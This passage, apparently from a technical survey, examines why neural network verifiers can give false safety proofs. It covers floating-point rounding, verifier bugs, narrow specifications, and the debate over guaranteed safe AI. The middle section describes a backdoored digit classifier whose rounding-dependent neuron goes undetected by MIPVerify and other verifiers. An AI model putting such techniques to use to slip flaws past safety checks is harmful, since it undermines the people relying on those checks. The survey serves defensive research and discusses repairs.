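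CROWN's loose bounds kept it from verifying false properties of the darkened images of handwritten digits. It verified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions. To make CROWN verify a false property, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network that exploits how CROWN merges consecutive layers when all the ReLUs between them are on. The merged layers round differently from the layers the computer runs.

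### A backdoor that depends on rounding

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge number such as 10^17. Adding the 1 last gives the exact answer, 1, but if the computer adds the 1 to ω first, rounding removes it and the answer is 0. Their network adds the 1 last, while the solvers inside MIPVerify set their own order of operations and computed 0.

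They used this neuron as a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. When the top-left pixel is above 0.05, the classifier adds one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause errors on 4.38% of images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. The true figure is 100%, since the attacker can always brighten the top-left pixel.

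| Verifier | Images checked | Wrongly declared safe |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| nnenum | 980 | 180 |
| RefinePoly | 980 | 33 |

nnenum and RefinePoly left the other images undecided. Zombori and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary, and Neurify's failure may have a separate cause, because some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. RefinePoly is a more worrying case. It combines an integer-programming solver with DeepPoly, whose developers had designed it to allow for rounding.

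Ordinary attacks exposed the backdoor that MIPVerify missed. PGD succeeded on more than 30% of images and another attack on more than 90%. It is therefore worth attacking the network implementation that will be deployed, even after a proof. But when Zombori and colleagues made the backdoor's switch depend on a pattern of several pixels, both attacks missed it too.

### What the repairs cost

Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel, and the difference between them is far larger than 1. About half the time, this disables the backdoor permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of images. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, so the defence has little downside, although the developer may have to repeat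 the verification with new random changes. The defence addresses only this kind of attack.

More general repairs have larger costs, which Jia and Rinard discuss but do not measure:

- Verifying a slightly larger region leaves some room for rounding, but an attacker can design a network that magnifies its rounding errors beyond any fixed margin.
- Exact arithmetic would remove the errors from the proof. The deployed network would have to use exact arithmetic too, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.
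- A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This takes less computation than exact arithmetic, but the result may no longer hold if the developer switches to a faster algorithm or a lower precision.
- Restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid can eliminate rounding errors, but researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show that careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. A verifier can correctly bound the exact output of a network and still fail to bound the output of the machine that runs it. A presentation by Continental (2026), the car-parts company, gives a small example, the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic:

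| Order of addition | Machine's result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. But if the verifier uses the second order and the deployed machine uses the first, the machine's result lies outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. They also argue that bounding the deployed output takes much more computation than bounding the output under exact arithmetic. Parallel hardware makes this harder because it may not add numbers in the same order every time. Continental announces two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, designed to allow for different orders of addition.

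### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing assumes that a small change to an input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. Rounding can break this assumption. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise to a pixel value of 0 can give 0.00123. Adding noise to a pixel value of 1 cannot, because the noise would have to be −0.99877, which the computer rounds to −0.999, giving 0.001. A classifier that uses the last digits could therefore detect which value the noise was added to, and give different answers for two inputs that should get nearly the same vote.

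*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes floating-point attacks on several kinds of robustness certificate, including those from smoothing. It uses interval arithmetic to repair the certificates for linear models. But it does not study how the success of its attacks on smoothing certificates relates to the error probability that those certificates already allow.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports that its researchers could not reproduce the smoothing attack. They point out that the certificate applies to a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, while the attack compared votes over finite samples, so an apparent counterexample could be a sampling error. They still consider the weakness real and propose a form of smoothing whose certificates remain valid under rounding.

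### Bugs in verifiers

Even if the arithmetic is exact, the verifier may contain a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice unless someone finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to have known counterexamples, so a verifier that reports the property as verified for those inputs must be wrong.

Researchers chose a random input near the edge of each permitted region, trained the network to misclassify it, and used adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere. They ran strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, so any verifier that reports one of the regions containing them as safe is wrong.

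α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both made false claims about networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of values with its mean. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools declared all nine regions safe when they split on neurons. Both relied on the same software library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

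The 2023 version of Marabou, another verifier, wrongly reported 29 of 30 regions as safe on three other networks, including two vision transformers. In that year's competition, Marabou also reported every property in the vision-transformer benchmark as proved, and the organisers later found that its results were unsound. ACT reported the same result on that benchmark in 2026. Marabou's failure is a good reason to ask for more evidence, though it doesn't show that ACT is wrong.

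No verifier returned an incorrect result for the benchmark's fully connected ReLU networks or its ReLU networks with ordinary convolutional layers. The known bugs were in less common features, which developers had probably tested less.

Competition records are harder to interpret. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together for 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
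|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Many of these are not false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) explains that NeuralSAT and CORA gave correct answers but lost points because of their output format.

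The organisers have also changed how they judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of a specification's limits, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample just outside the permitted region. In 2026 a counterexample's input has to meet its limits exactly. If its output misses the limit by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise a tool that answered "safe".

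A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so answering "safe" gains points on average if the chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94%. That threshold is reasonable for a contest but far too low for most safety decisions. The real threshold is even lower because some false answers go undetected.

The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every property has a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This makes false proofs easy to identify, but it also lets a developer avoid penalties by never answering "safe" on this benchmark. Zhou and colleagues included properties without planted counterexamples in the original benchmark to prevent this.

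### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can reduce the need for trust by writing out its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the centred square of half-width 1/2 in the worked example, the proof that y ≤ 1 has one line for each on/off pattern:

| ReLUs that are on | Output y | Limits to add together |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 | x1 ≤ 1/2, twice |
| relu(x1 + x2) | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1/2 and x2 ≤ 1/2 |
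| relu(x1 − x2) | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1/2 and −x2 ≤ 1/2 |
| none | 0 | none needed |

The checker confirms that the four patterns cover every case and adds up the limits with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, so bugs and rounding errors in the verifier can't make a false proof pass. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that a suitable combination of limits exists for every branch that a linear program can rule out.

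The proof needs at least one line for every branch, so it can become very large. It also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the deployed machine. Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to particular verifiers, so it can't be used to test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "safe" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

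ACT includes a simpler check, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the verifier's bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals an error in the verifier, but finding no such value doesn't prove the bounds are right.

### Specifications that miss the harm

A proof can also be correct but verify the wrong property. MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, concerns robots that recognise indoor objects while their camera moves. Its specification is too narrow because the example limits, a movement of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, are much smaller than the movements of a working robot. It is also too broad because it lets every pixel vary separately within those limits, and so covers many images that no camera position would produce.

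The usual limit on the change to each pixel can also exclude images that look almost the same to a person. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by far more than 2/255, so the certificate may not cover the rotated image.

A list of forbidden actions can fail when harm develops over several steps. SafeAdapt's rule forbids actions that might lead directly to an unsafe state. If a car accelerates towards a wall, no single action breaks this rule until the car is too close to stop, and then every action does. SafeAdapt excludes this case by assuming that a safe action always exists, but someone still has to show that the assumption holds.

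Requiring the system to remain in a region where it can always stay safe solves this problem, provided its motion is modeled correctly. The competition's cersyve benchmark uses this kind of specification for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines the controller, the equations of motion and the safety constraints, and the verifier must check every state within fixed limits.

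### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The verifier would produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

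Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models of the world, while the most important threats arise in the physical world, which is too complex to model accurately. Even a good model would need measurements of the world's current state that nobody can obtain. He also doubts that AI will improve these models enough to help before dangerous systems arrive.

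For example, a verifier might prove that the software in a machine that makes DNA rejects every sequence on a list. Proving that the machine can never make anything harmful would require a model of how every possible sequence could affect living things. The proof about the list would be useful, but it would be badly misleading to describe it as proof that the machine can't make anything harmful.

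Supporters of the programme reply that its guarantees are explicitly relative to a world model. The model doesn't have to predict everything, because it can allow for a range of possible outcomes, as a relaxation does. Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, makes a similar argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), emphasising well-defined uses. The argument is convincing for a power grid or a warehouse robot, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. A model broad enough to include all those effects might be unable to rule out harm.

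Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no recorded incorrect results. AI can therefore already speed up building verifiers, which weakens Dickson's doubt about its usefulness. But other people supplied Vibecheck's networks and specifications, so its success is little evidence that AI can build a trustworthy model of the physical world.

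The control examples still depend heavily on that model. For instance, the certificate for Clement and colleagues' model car is only as reliable as the learned approximation of how the car moves. For now, Dickson's objection is strong against promises of safety in the world at large, but the programme remains promising for systems whose surroundings engineers can describe and monitor.

### What a "verified" claim should include

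The word "verified" is informative only if the developer also states what was proved and under what conditions. The competition's benchmark of networks trained to be provable gives a concrete case. One of its networks has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A full statement of that result would include:

| Item | For this network | What to check in other claims |
|---|---|---|
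| Property | The network gives the correct class | Whether a violation corresponds to the harm that matters |
| Region | Changes of up to 2/255 per pixel around each certified test image | Whether real inputs fall inside it |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit or 64-bit in the verifier | Whether the proof covers the deployed hardware and software |
| Confidence | None needed for the certified images; about 1.2 points of margin for the accuracy on new images, at 95% confidence | Whether the sample was fresh, which matters for certified boxes of weights |
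| Assumptions | Correct labels, unchanged weights, a sound verifier and, for new images, the same distribution | Conditions such as SCORE's mixing assumption, or a test distribution that resembles real use |
| Undecided cases | 6.58% of images after 1,000 seconds each | Whether they could change the conclusion |

Undecided cases can affect a comparison between networks as well as a single result. If the verifier could settle all of them, this network's certified accuracy would be between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider network in the same benchmark has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier left 14.33% of its images undecided, so its true figure could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.
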